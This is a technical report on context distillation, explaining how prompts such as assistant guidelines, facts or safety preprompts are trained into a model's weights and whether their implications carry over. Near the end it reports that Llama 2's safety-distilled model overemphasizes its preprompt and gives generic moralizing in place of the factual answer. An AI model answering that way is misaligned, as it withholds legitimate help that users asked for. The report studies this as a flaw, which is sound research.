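# Context distillation and whether it teaches a model the consequences of information

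## What context distillation is and what counts as internalizing a consequence

Context distillation trains a language model to behave as if a certain text were in its prompt when it isn't. The text may be guidelines for an assistant, the definition of a new word, a news report or a character description. Training moves some or all of the text's effect into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the technique, which was developed at the AI company Anthropic to build an assistant's manner into a model. Researchers have since used it for task instructions, worked examples and new facts.

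Most of the difficulty is in the words "some part of it". If a notice in a model's prompt says that a bridge has closed, the model can report the closure. It can also warn that a bus will not come, though the notice doesn't mention buses. After training, the model may well still report the closure but no longer warn about the bus.

### Prompts, weights and why people move text from one to the other

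A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

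A model's prediction of the next token depends on all the text before it, which is why prompts work. A prompt is the text a person gives the model to answer or continue. Developers usually put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before the user's text. The one for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long. Adding a new fact or a few examples to the prompt changes the model's answers without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Jurafsky and Martin note that its effects are lost when the conversation ends.

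In work on context distillation, "context" usually means the text whose effect the training should preserve, rather than all the text before the next token, which is the textbook meaning. This report uses the narrower meaning from here on.

Leaving that text in the prompt is the simplest policy and often a sensible one, but the model must process the text again at every use, and the text takes up room in a prompt of limited length. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, point out that instructions and written-out reasoning can be more than ten times as long as the input they accompany. Developers may also want what a model learns to persist. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, observe that insights from one session disappear at the next reset, so the model has to work them out again from the prompt. A developer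 may also want a character or a set of values to hold even without a system prompt. Askell and colleagues had already speculated that repeated rounds of distillation might load a model with "a long-term memory or pseudo-identity".

Developers usually change a model's weights by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on new text to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many experiments train a LoRA adapter instead. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this technique, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to each layer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. The adapted model uses W + ΔW in place of a weight matrix W, and removing the adapter restores the original model.

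### The procedure in four steps

Suppose a bridge in an invented river town has closed, and the context is this notice: "Alder Bridge closed to all traffic on 3 March. It will not reopen this year." The model's training data ended before March, so its weights contain nothing about the closure. They do contain the facts that the usual road from the station to the hospital crosses Alder Bridge, that the next crossing is three kilometres upstream, and that Bus 12 runs over the bridge.

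Distilling this notice takes four steps:

1. Put the notice in the prompt of a teacher. The teacher is usually a copy of the very model that is to change.
2. Choose the distillation inputs, which are the questions or passages on which the comparison will run. "Is Alder Bridge open?" is an obvious one.
3. Run the teacher on each input, with the notice in its prompt. Record the answers it writes, the probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens, or both.
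4. Give the same inputs to the student, the model in training, without the notice. Adjust its weights to bring its output closer to the teacher's.

In symbols, let C be the context, x an input, y an answer and y₍<t₎ the part of the answer before position t. At each position the training compares

p_teacher(next token | C, x, y₍<t₎) with p_student(next token | x, y₍<t₎).

Both models receive the same input and the same partial answer, and only the teacher receives C. The standard measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions,

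D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens i. It is zero when P and Q agree everywhere, and it grows when Q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under P. Say that after "Alder Bridge is" the teacher puts 0.9 on "closed" and 0.1 on "open", while the student, with its old information, puts 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms the divergence of the student from the teacher is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Training pushes this number towards zero. (Swapping P and Q gives about 1.36, so the order matters.)

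*RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of the method as of November 2026. A question-writing model turns a document into synthetic questions, and the untrained model answers them with the document in its prompt. Training then fits a new LoRA adapter, separate for each document, to those answers with the document removed. *Prompt Distillation*, a practical guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a smaller example. The prompt contains an instruction to label the language of any text with a two-letter code, and after training, the model replies "ja" to a line of Japanese without being given the instruction. For an instruction like that, the model has to learn little more than to copy the teacher's behaviour. The bridge notice, by contrast, is useful mostly for what follows from it.

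Fine-tuning the model on the notice itself would be simpler because it needs no teacher, but it has a different effect from putting the notice in the prompt. Askell and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on a text makes that kind of text more probable, whereas placing the text in the prompt changes what the model predicts after it. For example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on that list does not expect 64 straight away, though it picks up the counting pattern if the sequence continues. Similarly, fine-tuning on the bridge notice makes notices about Alder Bridge more probable, but the training objective doesn't cover a passenger's question about a bus. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, turned to context distillation because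 earlier updates to the weights had taught models new facts without the inferences that models make when the same facts are in the prompt.

Context distillation also differs from ordinary distillation, the older technique it is named after, in which a developer trains one model, typically a small one, on the outputs of another, typically larger and more capable. In ordinary distillation the two models have different weights, and the student learns from that difference. In context distillation, as Snell and colleagues stress, teacher and student start with identical weights and differ only in the text they receive and the output they must predict. Ye and colleagues also use a mixed form, in which a larger model with the context teaches a smaller one without it. Inference is easier to study when the weights are identical, because the student could have drawn any conclusion the teacher draws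 from the bridge notice if it had been given the notice in its prompt before training. If the conclusion is missing after training, the reason cannot be that the student lacked the reasoning ability at the start.

### Restating, rewording and implication

After training, the student might restate that the bridge has closed when asked "Is Alder Bridge open?", a question from the distillation inputs. It might also answer correctly when the question is reworded in a way that the training did not use, such as "Has Alder Bridge shut?"

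Acting on an implication, a conclusion that the context supports but does not state, is a different achievement. A driver asks for the way from the station to the hospital, and the student gives the route over the upstream crossing. A patient whose usual route uses the closed bridge asks when they will arrive, and the student gives a later time. A passenger asks about Bus 12, and the student warns that the service has probably stopped or changed its route. The question about Bus 12 mentions neither the bridge nor a closure, so to answer well, the student must bring up the closure unprompted and combine it with what it already knew about the bus's route.

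Researchers in knowledge editing, the field concerned with changing particular facts inside a trained model, measure these things separately. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses "efficacy" for success on the original query and "generalization" for success on paraphrases. It also has scores for facts that follow logically from the change, for questions that combine the new fact with another one, and for other names of the same thing. The last category falls between rewording and implication, because "Is the old toll bridge open?" is a rewording only for someone who already knows that the old toll bridge is Alder Bridge. The boundary is therefore a little unclear, but the bus question is clearly an implication.

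Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, give the example of a model that can name Rishi Sunak as the new British prime minister but cannot name the prime minister's wife. They gave Qwen3-32B a set of realistic updates, such as new company heads and government officials, many of them fictional people, and had it answer questions without writing out any reasoning. After editing with ROME, a technique that rewrites a fact by directly altering selected weights, the model answered 90.3% of the original questions correctly, which would look like success if no other questions were asked. It answered only 37.7% of the reworded questions correctly and 3.0% of those that required using the new fact to reach another answer.

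A model that answers reworded questions correctly may still fail to infer a fact's consequences. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on answers to many paraphrases of the direct questions. It then correctly answered every reworded question and 86.5% of the questions that used the new fact as a step, but 36.5% of those that required two or three new facts together. Neither ROME nor this fine-tuning is context distillation, but implications vary in difficulty there too, so a good score on one-step inferences doesn't show whether the model can make longer ones.

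Padmanabhan and colleagues use the word "propagation" for the step from holding a fact to making inferences with it, and they ask what a model can say about what Sunak might do tomorrow. Such questions often have no single right answer, so researchers may use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a given text. For a text of n tokens, Jurafsky and Martin define it as P(text) raised to the power −1/n. A model that gives every actual token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four tokens each time. If the closure has propagated, the student's perplexity on a sentence such as "Bus 12 stops short of the river this spring" should fall.

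A distilled model's score is usually compared with the in-context score, which is how well the model does on the same test before distillation, with the context in its prompt. Snell and colleagues tried to build written task instructions into a model, scoring its answers by their overlap with reference answers. Before distillation, the model scored 43.4 with the instructions in its prompt and 9.0 without them. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without them, so the training recovered about three quarters of the benefit. The in-context score also helps keep tests of implication fair. If the original model overlooks Bus 12 even with the notice in its prompt, the same mistake by the student isn't evidence that distillation failed.

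Another check is specificity, the degree to which training leaves behaviour on unrelated inputs unchanged. A student that reports every bridge in town as closed would answer all the questions about Alder Bridge correctly but would be wrong about every bridge that is open.

### A stored fact and a stored list of answers

Two student models could train on the same hundred questions about Alder Bridge and learn different things. One might store the closure as a fact about the bridge that it can use in any reasoning about roads, while the other stores something closer to a list of which answers go with which forms of question. If both match the teacher on all hundred questions, they have the same training loss, and more questions of the same sort would not distinguish them. Finding out which kind of student context distillation produces requires testing on other kinds of input.

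Snell and colleagues faced a small version of this problem. They trained a student to perform one of four classification tasks according to a number in its prompt, while the teacher had the written instructions. Suppose "[0]" means judging whether a film review is favourable, and "[1]" means deciding whether a news article is about sport. If film reviews always come with "[0]" in training, the student can ignore the number and infer the task from the type of text. So they also tested the student with the wrong number attached. A student that follows the numbers should then do badly at the task the text suggests.

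They measured this after a second round of training had reassigned the numbers. A student whose training texts always came with their own task's number scored 68% with the right number and 61% with the wrong one, so it was largely ignoring the numbers. A student trained with every type of text under every number scored 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one. The two students were therefore only 2 points apart on the ordinary test but 45 points apart with mismatched numbers, although their training differed only in the choice of inputs.

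For the bridge notice, a question that the training did not cover serves the same purpose as the mismatched number. The question's value depends on knowing what the distillation inputs contained. If they included "Is Bus 12 running?" and the teacher's answer, then a student that later answers correctly about Bus 12 is repeating what it was trained on, however much inference the teacher needed. If the inputs contained nothing about buses, the same answer is evidence that the student used the closure.

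Failures are also ambiguous. A student that sends the passenger to wait for Bus 12 may never have stored the closure, or it may have stored it but not applied it to a question about buses. Asking it directly whether Alder Bridge is open helps separate these cases. A student can also fall between them, for instance by using the closure whenever a question is about driving but missing it when the question is about a timetable.

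## The training loss and what it leaves open

Whether a student stores the bridge closure or only a list of answers depends partly on what the training loss measures. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, write the objective of context distillation as an average over inputs x:

L = E_x [ D_KL( p_teacher(y | C, x) ‖ p_student(y | x) ) ].

Here y is a whole answer, so the divergence compares the two models' probabilities for every answer they could write. Nobody can list all those answers, but the loss splits into manageable pieces. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log of the ratio between teacher and student is a sum with one term per token. Averaging over answers that the teacher writes gives

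D_KL = E_(y from teacher) [ Σₜ D_KL( p_teacher(next token | C, x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_student(next token | x, y₍<t₎) ) ].

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the successive actions of an AI agent. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) estimates the sum by having the teacher write answers to a set of questions and adding up the divergences token by token. Other versions reverse the order of the two distributions or let the student write the answers, and *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) lists several of them.

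### Which tokens move the weights

Suppose the crossing upstream of Alder Bridge is a tunnel. A driver asks how to get from the station to the hospital, and the teacher, with the closure notice in its prompt, begins "Take the". For the next token it gives 0.9 to "tunnel" and 0.1 to "bridge". The student, without the notice, gives 0.2 and 0.8. These probabilities match the earlier example of "closed" and "open", so the loss at this token is again about 1.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The words "Take the" add almost nothing to the loss, because both models would begin that way. If someone asks for the capital of Peru, the notice makes no difference, so the two distributions agree at every token and the loss is zero.

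The size of the weight update follows the same pattern. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so it is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 for "tunnel" and +0.7 for "bridge". Training therefore raises the score for "tunnel" and lowers the score for "bridge". Where the distributions agree, every slope is zero. Padmanabhan and colleagues make this point about definitions, noting that only tokens the definition helps to predict contribute to the update. Since teacher and student usually start with identical weights, any disagreement at the start of training must come from the context.

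That holds only at the start. The student uses the same weights for every question, so an update that teaches it about Alder Bridge can also change its answers about other bridges. Suppose both models initially gave "open" a probability of 0.95 for another bridge, which is open, and the student's probability has since fallen to 0.6. The loss on that question is about 0.33 nats, and training would move the student back toward 0.95, but only if the question is among the distillation inputs.

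### Full distributions, the top few tokens and sampled text

The token-level loss requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Snell and colleagues put typical vocabularies at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, which makes the full distributions hard to store, so they approximated each one with 100 tokens sampled from it. Askell and colleagues kept the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens and combined the rest into a 51st category, so their student could learn the total probability of the remaining tokens but not how it was divided among them.

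A method that uses fewer resources keeps only the text the teacher wrote and trains the student to predict it, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The expected loss is then the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, a measure of how spread out the teacher's distribution is. Training the student doesn't change the teacher's entropy, so, as Gou and colleagues note, the same student distribution minimizes both losses.

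They agree only on average, though. In the bridge example, the teacher writes "tunnel" nine times in ten, and the slope on that token's score is then 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The tenth time it writes "bridge" and the slope is +0.2. The average is −0.7, as before, but any single sample is off, and one in ten pushes the wrong way. If training repeats a small fixed set of samples many times, the student can also fit the accidents of the set, including the occasional "bridge". (Always taking the teacher's most probable token would remove the noise but change the target, since the student would then learn to say "tunnel" with certainty.)

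Experiments differ on how much this matters. On a task that involved reversing the input, Bhargava and colleagues varied how many of the top tokens they kept. For a dataset of a given size, the student generalized only above a threshold number of tokens, which they suspected more data would lower. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two losses in a system that predicts a LoRA adapter from a document. On SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases from a passage, training on the teacher's probabilities for its top 16 tokens gave 81.9% of the in-context score, and training on sampled text alone gave 76.3%. The gap was wider when the system had to absorb the question instead of the passage, which it had never been trained to do. It then recovered 38.5% of the reference answer's words with the probabilities and 23.5% without them.

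Gou and colleagues, however, found no clear gain from full distributions in six text-adventure games. Students trained on sampled text recovered an average of 84.2% of the benefit of having past attempts in the prompt, compared with 82.0% for students trained on full distributions. The samples included the teacher's written reasoning, so each was far longer than a short SQuAD answer, which may be why the missing probabilities mattered less. None of the three comparisons scored implications separately from stated facts, so they don't show whether full distributions help with inference specifically.

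### Zero loss on every input, and on a sample

A simple argument for why context distillation should transfer every implication starts from a perfect loss. If the loss were zero on every input anyone could type, the student without the notice would give each answer exactly the probability that the teacher gives it with the notice, because KL divergence is zero only when two distributions are equal. The student would warn passengers about Bus 12 as often as the teacher does, so transfer would be complete by definition, whatever had happened inside the student's weights.

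The argument is valid, but no training run can meet its premise. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens, and training covers a tiny sample of them. The formal definition of internalization that Charakorn and colleagues give has the same gap. They collect a set D_C of questions about a context C, with the teacher's answers, and define internalization as the search for new weights θ_C that solve

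min over θ_C of E_((x, y) in D_C) [ KL( p_θ(y | x, C) ‖ p_θC(y | x) ) ],

where θ stands for the original weights. Internalization succeeds, on their account, when the model with the new weights behaves as though the context were in its prompt. The formula covers the questions in D_C, whereas the criterion for success covers every question.

Charakorn and colleagues distilled each passage from 100 SQuAD examples using only the test question as training input, and the student reached 98.8% of the in-context score. When they instead used questions that another model had generated from the passage, the student reached 50.6% with 20 questions, 60.1% with 50, and 65.0% with 100. The answers were all phrases in the passage, so a student can miss even stated facts if its training questions don't ask about them. They expected hundreds or thousands of questions to raise the score well above 65%.

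A hundred questions about Alder Bridge would restrict the student's weights without determining them uniquely. A toy student with two adjustable numbers shows why. On the route question, the student's odds of answering "tunnel" rather than "bridge" start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 1/4. The teacher's odds are 9, so training has to multiply the student's odds by 36. One adjustable number, the "closure" factor, multiplies the odds on every question where the closure matters. The other, the "wording" factor, multiplies them only when someone asks for driving directions. The loss on the route question is zero whenever the two factors multiply to 36. Now suppose the teacher warns about Bus 12 with probability 0.9, and the student did so with probability 0.2 before training. Only the closure factor affects that question.

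| Closure factor | Wording factor | Loss on the route question | Probability of a warning about Bus 12 | Loss on the Bus 12 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 36 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.15 |

If the route question is the only training input, these three students all have the same loss, and the training procedure determines which one results. If it starts both factors at 1 and adjusts their logarithms at the same rate, the result is the student in the middle row, which has half learned the implication. Adding the Bus 12 question to the distillation inputs would raise the closure factor to 36, but a correct answer about Bus 12 would then no longer be evidence that the student had inferred it.

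Real models have far more weights, and nobody can sort them neatly into closure weights and wording weights, but the same freedom exists. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) use mathematical examples and case studies to argue that language models with zero or nearly zero KL divergence between them can behave very differently. In context distillation, for example, Snell and colleagues' student models looked alike until the task numbers stopped matching the texts.

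So the loss allows full transfer but doesn't require it. How much transfer happens depends on which inputs the developer chooses and which of the many low-loss solutions training tends to reach.

### Predicting the adapter from the document

Distillation normally needs a fresh training run for each context, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes as too slow for interactive use. In 2023, Mu and colleagues avoided separate training for each instruction by training a model to compress any instruction into a few stored activations. Doc-to-LoRA applies the same idea to documents, compressing them into weights instead of activations.

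The system uses a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is a set of weights for another network. The document passes through the target model, whose weights stay fixed, and each layer produces a vector for every token. The hypernetwork condenses any number of vectors from each layer into eight summary vectors. It turns each summary vector into one row of a matrix A and one column of a matrix B, and the product BA is the change to that layer's weights. These changes form a LoRA adapter. To train the hypernetwork, Charakorn and colleagues used about 3.2 million passages, most with ten generated questions each. The teacher answered with the passage in its prompt, and the student answered with the predicted adapter in place. Training adjusted the hypernetwork's weights, rather than the adapter directly, to reduce the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's outputs. This took about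 five days on eight high-end GPUs for a target model with two billion weights. After that, producing an adapter for a new document takes one pass and less than a second.

On the 100 SQuAD examples, the predicted adapters reached 86.6% of the in-context score. Separate distillation on 100 questions reached 65.0% and took more than ten minutes per passage. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the millions of passages expose the hypernetwork to a much wider range of questions than any one passage provides. Another possible reason is that the hypernetwork receives the document but not the questions, so it cannot tailor an adapter to the ten questions that accompany a passage, as separate training can. In terms of the toy student, this makes the wording factor harder to rely on.

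The choice of inputs still affects the result. The first of the two prompts for generating questions called for ones that could be answered from the passage alone, which would exclude the Bus 12 question because the notice doesn't give the bus's route. All the questions were also about the passage. When Charakorn and colleagues had the system absorb an unrelated book chapter and then tested it on SQuAD questions, it scored 0.126, while the original model with the same chapter in its prompt scored 0.175. They suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to treat every question as being about the document, and they propose adding irrelevant questions to the training data.

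Its record on reasoning is mixed. In tests of at most 500 examples per dataset, it reached 81.4% of the in-context score on SQuAD and 65.5% on DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic over the passage. But it reached 90.6% on ROPES, where questions require applying background knowledge to a situation. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) tested a task closer to the Bus 12 question, in which a model had to combine facts from different sources. The model combined its existing knowledge well with facts in the prompt, but less reliably with facts in a generated adapter. It also reached some correct answers without following the links between the facts, so accuracy alone would overstate how well it reasoned.

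Hypernetworks now work for much larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) produces adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With an adapter, the model correctly predicts 84.9% of the next tokens in an unseen document, about 22 percentage points more than without one. This measures how well the model can restate the document, and tests on practical tasks are the project's next step.

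### What zero loss on the training inputs cannot supply

Two further limits would remain even if a student matched its teacher perfectly on every distillation input. The argument for each is based on the form of the objective, not on experiments.

The loss doesn't teach the student any implication that the teacher fails to draw. If the teacher reads the notice and still tells the passenger to wait for Bus 12, a student that matches the teacher learns the same mistake. The student may still happen to do better on questions outside the training set, but the loss doesn't train it to do so. A developer can improve the teacher's answers before distilling them. Gou and colleagues, for example, prompted their teacher to reason at greater length and found that the student did better afterwards.

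Distilling two contexts separately also gives no signal about conclusions that need both. Suppose the town posts a second notice, which closes the tunnel to lorries. Together the notices imply that a lorry can use neither crossing, but neither teacher has both. If no training question mentions lorries, both losses can be zero even if the student hasn't learned this. Adding a lorry driver's question to the training for each notice doesn't help. The teacher with the bridge notice recommends the tunnel, say with probability 0.9, and the teacher with the tunnel notice recommends the bridge with the same probability. Minimizing the sum of the two losses makes the student average its teachers' probabilities, so it recommends each crossing half the time and never says that both are closed to lorries. Snell and colleagues add losses in this way when several contexts are too long for one prompt, and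 they recommend it for instructions that are independent.

Distilling the notices in sequence weakens this second limit. Bhargava and colleagues distilled a news item about the arrest of Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, and then used the resulting model as the teacher for an item about his release. That teacher had the second item in its prompt and the first in its weights, so it could in principle draw conclusions from both. The final student answered 77.5% of 20 questions about the two events correctly, compared with 80% for the original model with both items in its prompt. However, the questions tested recall, and to draw a joint conclusion the teacher would have to reason with a fact it had learned by distillation.

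Experiments with separate adapters are consistent with the argument but don't rule out another explanation. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) used NarrativeQA, a test of questions about long stories, to compare a single adapter with several adapters that were each trained on part of a long text. The single adapter did better with all four models tested. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026) found that accuracy collapses when the system adds together the adapters of several documents. In both cases the adapters may have interfered with one another, which would also damage answers that need only one document.

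The direct remedy is to give one teacher both contexts. Charakorn and colleagues did this within single documents. In the last stage of training, they often split a passage into up to eight pieces. The hypernetwork processed each piece separately, while the teacher received the whole passage, so a question that needed two of the pieces could contribute to the loss.

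## Distilling assistant guidelines over general text

Charakorn and colleagues compared student and teacher on questions about a particular document. In 2021, Askell and colleagues had used general text not chosen to suit the context. Their context was a prompt meant to make a language model trained only to continue text behave like a helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) assistant.

### Fourteen conversations with an invented assistant

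The HHH prompt was about 4,600 words long. Two members of the team wrote it ad hoc, before the team built any of its own tests. The GitHub user jareddk posted the text as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. The prompt opens with a short description of an assistant that is polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", that adds caveats when it is unsure, and that doesn't let caution interfere too much with being useful.

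The rest of the prompt is fourteen invented conversations. In one, a person asks whether salting spaghetti water matters, and the assistant eventually suggests a taste test with two pots. In another, a person asks about the 1996 election in Bangladesh. The assistant recommends looking it up because its memory is hazy, and offers a guess only when pressed. The prompt contains no example of the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous.

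The models could process 8,192 tokens at a time, and the prompt left only about 1,500 of them free, which was a good reason to move the prompt into the weights. Askell and colleagues had two objections to the obvious method, fine-tuning on the prompt. First, it is hard to train on only fourteen conversations without damaging a model's other abilities. Second, as described earlier, training on a text has a different effect from putting it in the prompt.

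The HHH prompt contains fourteen conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Fine-tuning a model on the prompt makes it more likely to produce conversations about the same subjects, such as spaghetti and Bangladeshi elections. Putting the prompt in the model's context makes it predict another conversation with the same assistant, on any subject. "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" uses context distillation, with text from a large corpus as the inputs, to train the model to behave as if the prompt were in its context.

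### One large teacher for students of every size

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the same method and described it step by step in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Half of the distillation inputs came from the pretraining data, the mixture of web pages, books and code on which the models were first trained. They placed each passage after the HHH prompt and a marker that opens the user's turn, as if a user had typed it to start a new conversation. The other half came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, with the question as the user's turn and a top-rated human answer as the assistant's.

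The teacher, a model with 52 billion weights, processed each text with the prompt placed before it. The students then processed the same text without the prompt and trained on the 51-category KL divergence described earlier. Training took 350 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 400 billion used in pretraining.

Neither model wrote any text during this process, which limits what the student can learn from each position. Suppose a Stack Exchange answer begins "You need to". The teacher, imitating the assistant in its prompt, might give substantial probability to "It" as the first word, because that assistant often begins with "It sounds like". The student learns to give "It" the same probability. But the answer's actual first word is "You", so the student can't learn from this example what the teacher would have written after "It". The student must rely on other examples and on what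 it has already learned about how such assistants talk.

General text works better for distilling guidelines than for distilling facts. An assistant's manner affects almost every answer it gives, so half the inputs contain places where the prompt is likely to matter. The notice about Alder Bridge would change the teacher's predictions on almost none of them, so the student would learn almost nothing about the closure.

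The students had between 13 million and 52 billion weights, and all learned from the 52-billion-weight teacher. Bai and colleagues note that the largest student's loss fell very low because the model was being distilled into itself. A smaller student had to match both the prompt's effect and the larger model's better predictions about programming, history and everything else. Its training mixed context distillation with ordinary distillation, so any improvement could have come from either. Training a control student on the same teacher without the prompt would separate the two effects.

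There was a reason to use the larger teacher, though. Askell and colleagues found that small models wrote worse Python code with the HHH prompt in place, apparently because it confused them, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did better. A student distilled from a small model would have learned the same problem.

### How the distilled models compared with prompted ones

To measure alignment, Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 test items, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. Each item has a request and two possible answers, and the model gets credit for favouring the better one. They scored an answer a to a request q by

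I(a, q) = log[ P(a | q) / P(a) ],

which measures how much the request raises the answer's probability. Raw probability would penalize longer answers.

Prompting improved the scores, and distillation had a similar effect. Across all their tests, the team judged distillation to be about as good as prompting in many cases but not all. The alignment test was too small to show whether distillation was slightly worse. At an accuracy near 75%, 200 items give a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and 50 items give about 6. Bai and colleagues later trained a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. It reached 86% on the same items, far above the prompted and distilled models.

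Contractors held open-ended conversations with two models at once and picked the more helpful and honest answer to each message. Distilled models won 46% of the comparisons with fully prompted models of the same size, at both 13 billion and 52 billion weights. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence that distillation lost something.

The result looks less impressive next to models with just one example conversation in their prompt, which won 44% of their comparisons at 13 billion weights and 47% at 52 billion. On this measure, distilling all fourteen conversations worked about as well as leaving one of them in the prompt. The team didn't include models without any prompt, since these would probably have failed to keep to the dialogue format. Without that baseline, we can't calculate how much of the prompt's benefit the students kept, as Snell and colleagues could for task instructions.

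The distilled model was still useful. Bai and colleagues used the 52-billion-weight version to collect their first 86,000 human comparisons of answers. It was also their starting point for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people prefer.

The toxicity tests are harder to interpret because the models received different inputs. The team took 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and had each model continue every opening 25 times. The plain models received only the opening, while the prompted and distilled models received it inside a request to complete the sentence with something non-toxic. An automated detector gave the prompted and distilled models lower toxicity scores than the plain ones, with little difference between prompted and distilled models at larger sizes. Some of the improvement may have come from the request.

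Askell and colleagues checked other abilities with LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Both the prompt and distillation lowered accuracy slightly, by about as much for large models as for small ones. Changing how the passages were formatted affected accuracy much more. The distilled models presumably inherited the small loss from their prompted teacher.

Without a prompt at test time, the distilled model scored higher on the HHH items than the model fine-tuned on the fourteen conversations. Adding a short prompt after training removed most of that advantage. Two example conversations were enough to improve the fine-tuned model's score.

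This fits the example of counting from 1 to 63, where the fine-tuned model picked up the pattern once the sequence had started. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model about the HHH assistant without making it behave like that assistant by default, and a short prompt could cue the behavior. If so, much of distillation's effect was to make the model behave like the assistant from the first word, rather than to improve its grasp of what the guidelines imply.

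### Refusals that the prompt never demonstrated

A model could pass most of these tests by reproducing the assistant's manner. In one honesty item that Bai and colleagues print, a person asks how American presidential elections work. The worse answer is a fluent explanation with mistakes in it, while in the better one the assistant admits ignorance and suggests Google. The assistant does almost exactly the same in the prompt's conversation about Bangladesh, where it also suggests Google. A model that favours the better answer may only be applying that example to another country.

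The harmlessness items come closer to testing an unstated consequence. The prompt's description of the assistant says it is happy to help with almost anything and doesn't mention harm. Yet prompted models scored better on harmlessness too, and in conversation they often avoided harmful behaviour. Askell and colleagues see this as a form of generalization.

This reluctance to do harm is generalization, but the model needn't have inferred it from the guidelines. The pretraining data presumably contain many polite, conscientious characters, few of whom help people commit crimes. If the prompt leads a model to write as such a character, it may become reluctant to do harm as well as polite. To infer a refusal, the model would have to work out that some other aim, such as being considerate, outweighs the instruction to help with almost anything. A test item with two ready-made answers can't show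 which of these happened.

The general inputs strengthen the result because nobody had selected them to teach refusals. A distilled student that avoided harm was therefore probably applying the assistant's character to requests that training had not targeted. But the models could already write this character, and distillation made it the default. That is a smaller task than adding a new fact and getting the model to revise its other conclusions.

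A more demanding test would apply a guideline from the prompt to a situation where its consequence isn't obvious. For example, suppose the prompt says that the assistant adds caveats when it is unsure, and a user asks it to turn an uncertain answer into a table with room only for names and dates. The guideline implies that the table should still mark the doubtful entries, perhaps with a question mark. If the prompted teacher does this and the student doesn't, distillation has transferred the habit of hedging in conversation but not the guideline's consequence for tables. Askell and colleagues describe no test of this form. Later projects distilled written policies together with reasoning about them and, in 2025 and 2026, constitutions, which state principles that such tests can use.

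### The safety preprompt of Llama 2

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's team used context distillation for a narrower purpose, to make the model's answers safer. The inputs were adversarial prompts that annotators had written to provoke unsafe answers. The team placed a safety "preprompt", such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before each one and had the model answer. It then fine-tuned the model on those answers with the preprompt removed. The student thus learned from the teacher's text rather than its probabilities.

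Annotators had also labelled each adversarial prompt with a risk category, so the team could write more specific preprompts. For requests involving misinformation, the team instructed the model to refute the false claim, give evidence with sources, and point the user to further reading. A safety reward model, trained on human judgements of which answers were safest, scored answers written with a generic preprompt higher than the model's ordinary answers, and answers written with a category-specific preprompt higher still. These scores measure the safety of text the team could use for training, not the student's behaviour after training. The category-specific preprompts also stated what a good answer should contain, which left little for the model to infer.

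The preprompt helped most when the original answer was poor. When the original was already good, the new answer was often less relevant, because the model overemphasized the preprompt and fell back on generic concerns. In one example, a user asks whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. Without context distillation, the model says no and explains that the symbol comes from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. With it, the model objects to stereotyping and remarks that people come in all shapes and sizes, but doesn't explain the symbol's origin.

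A responsible assistant would presumably correct the history, though this isn't stated in the preprompt. The original answer corrected it, but the distilled one repeated the preprompt's general theme instead.

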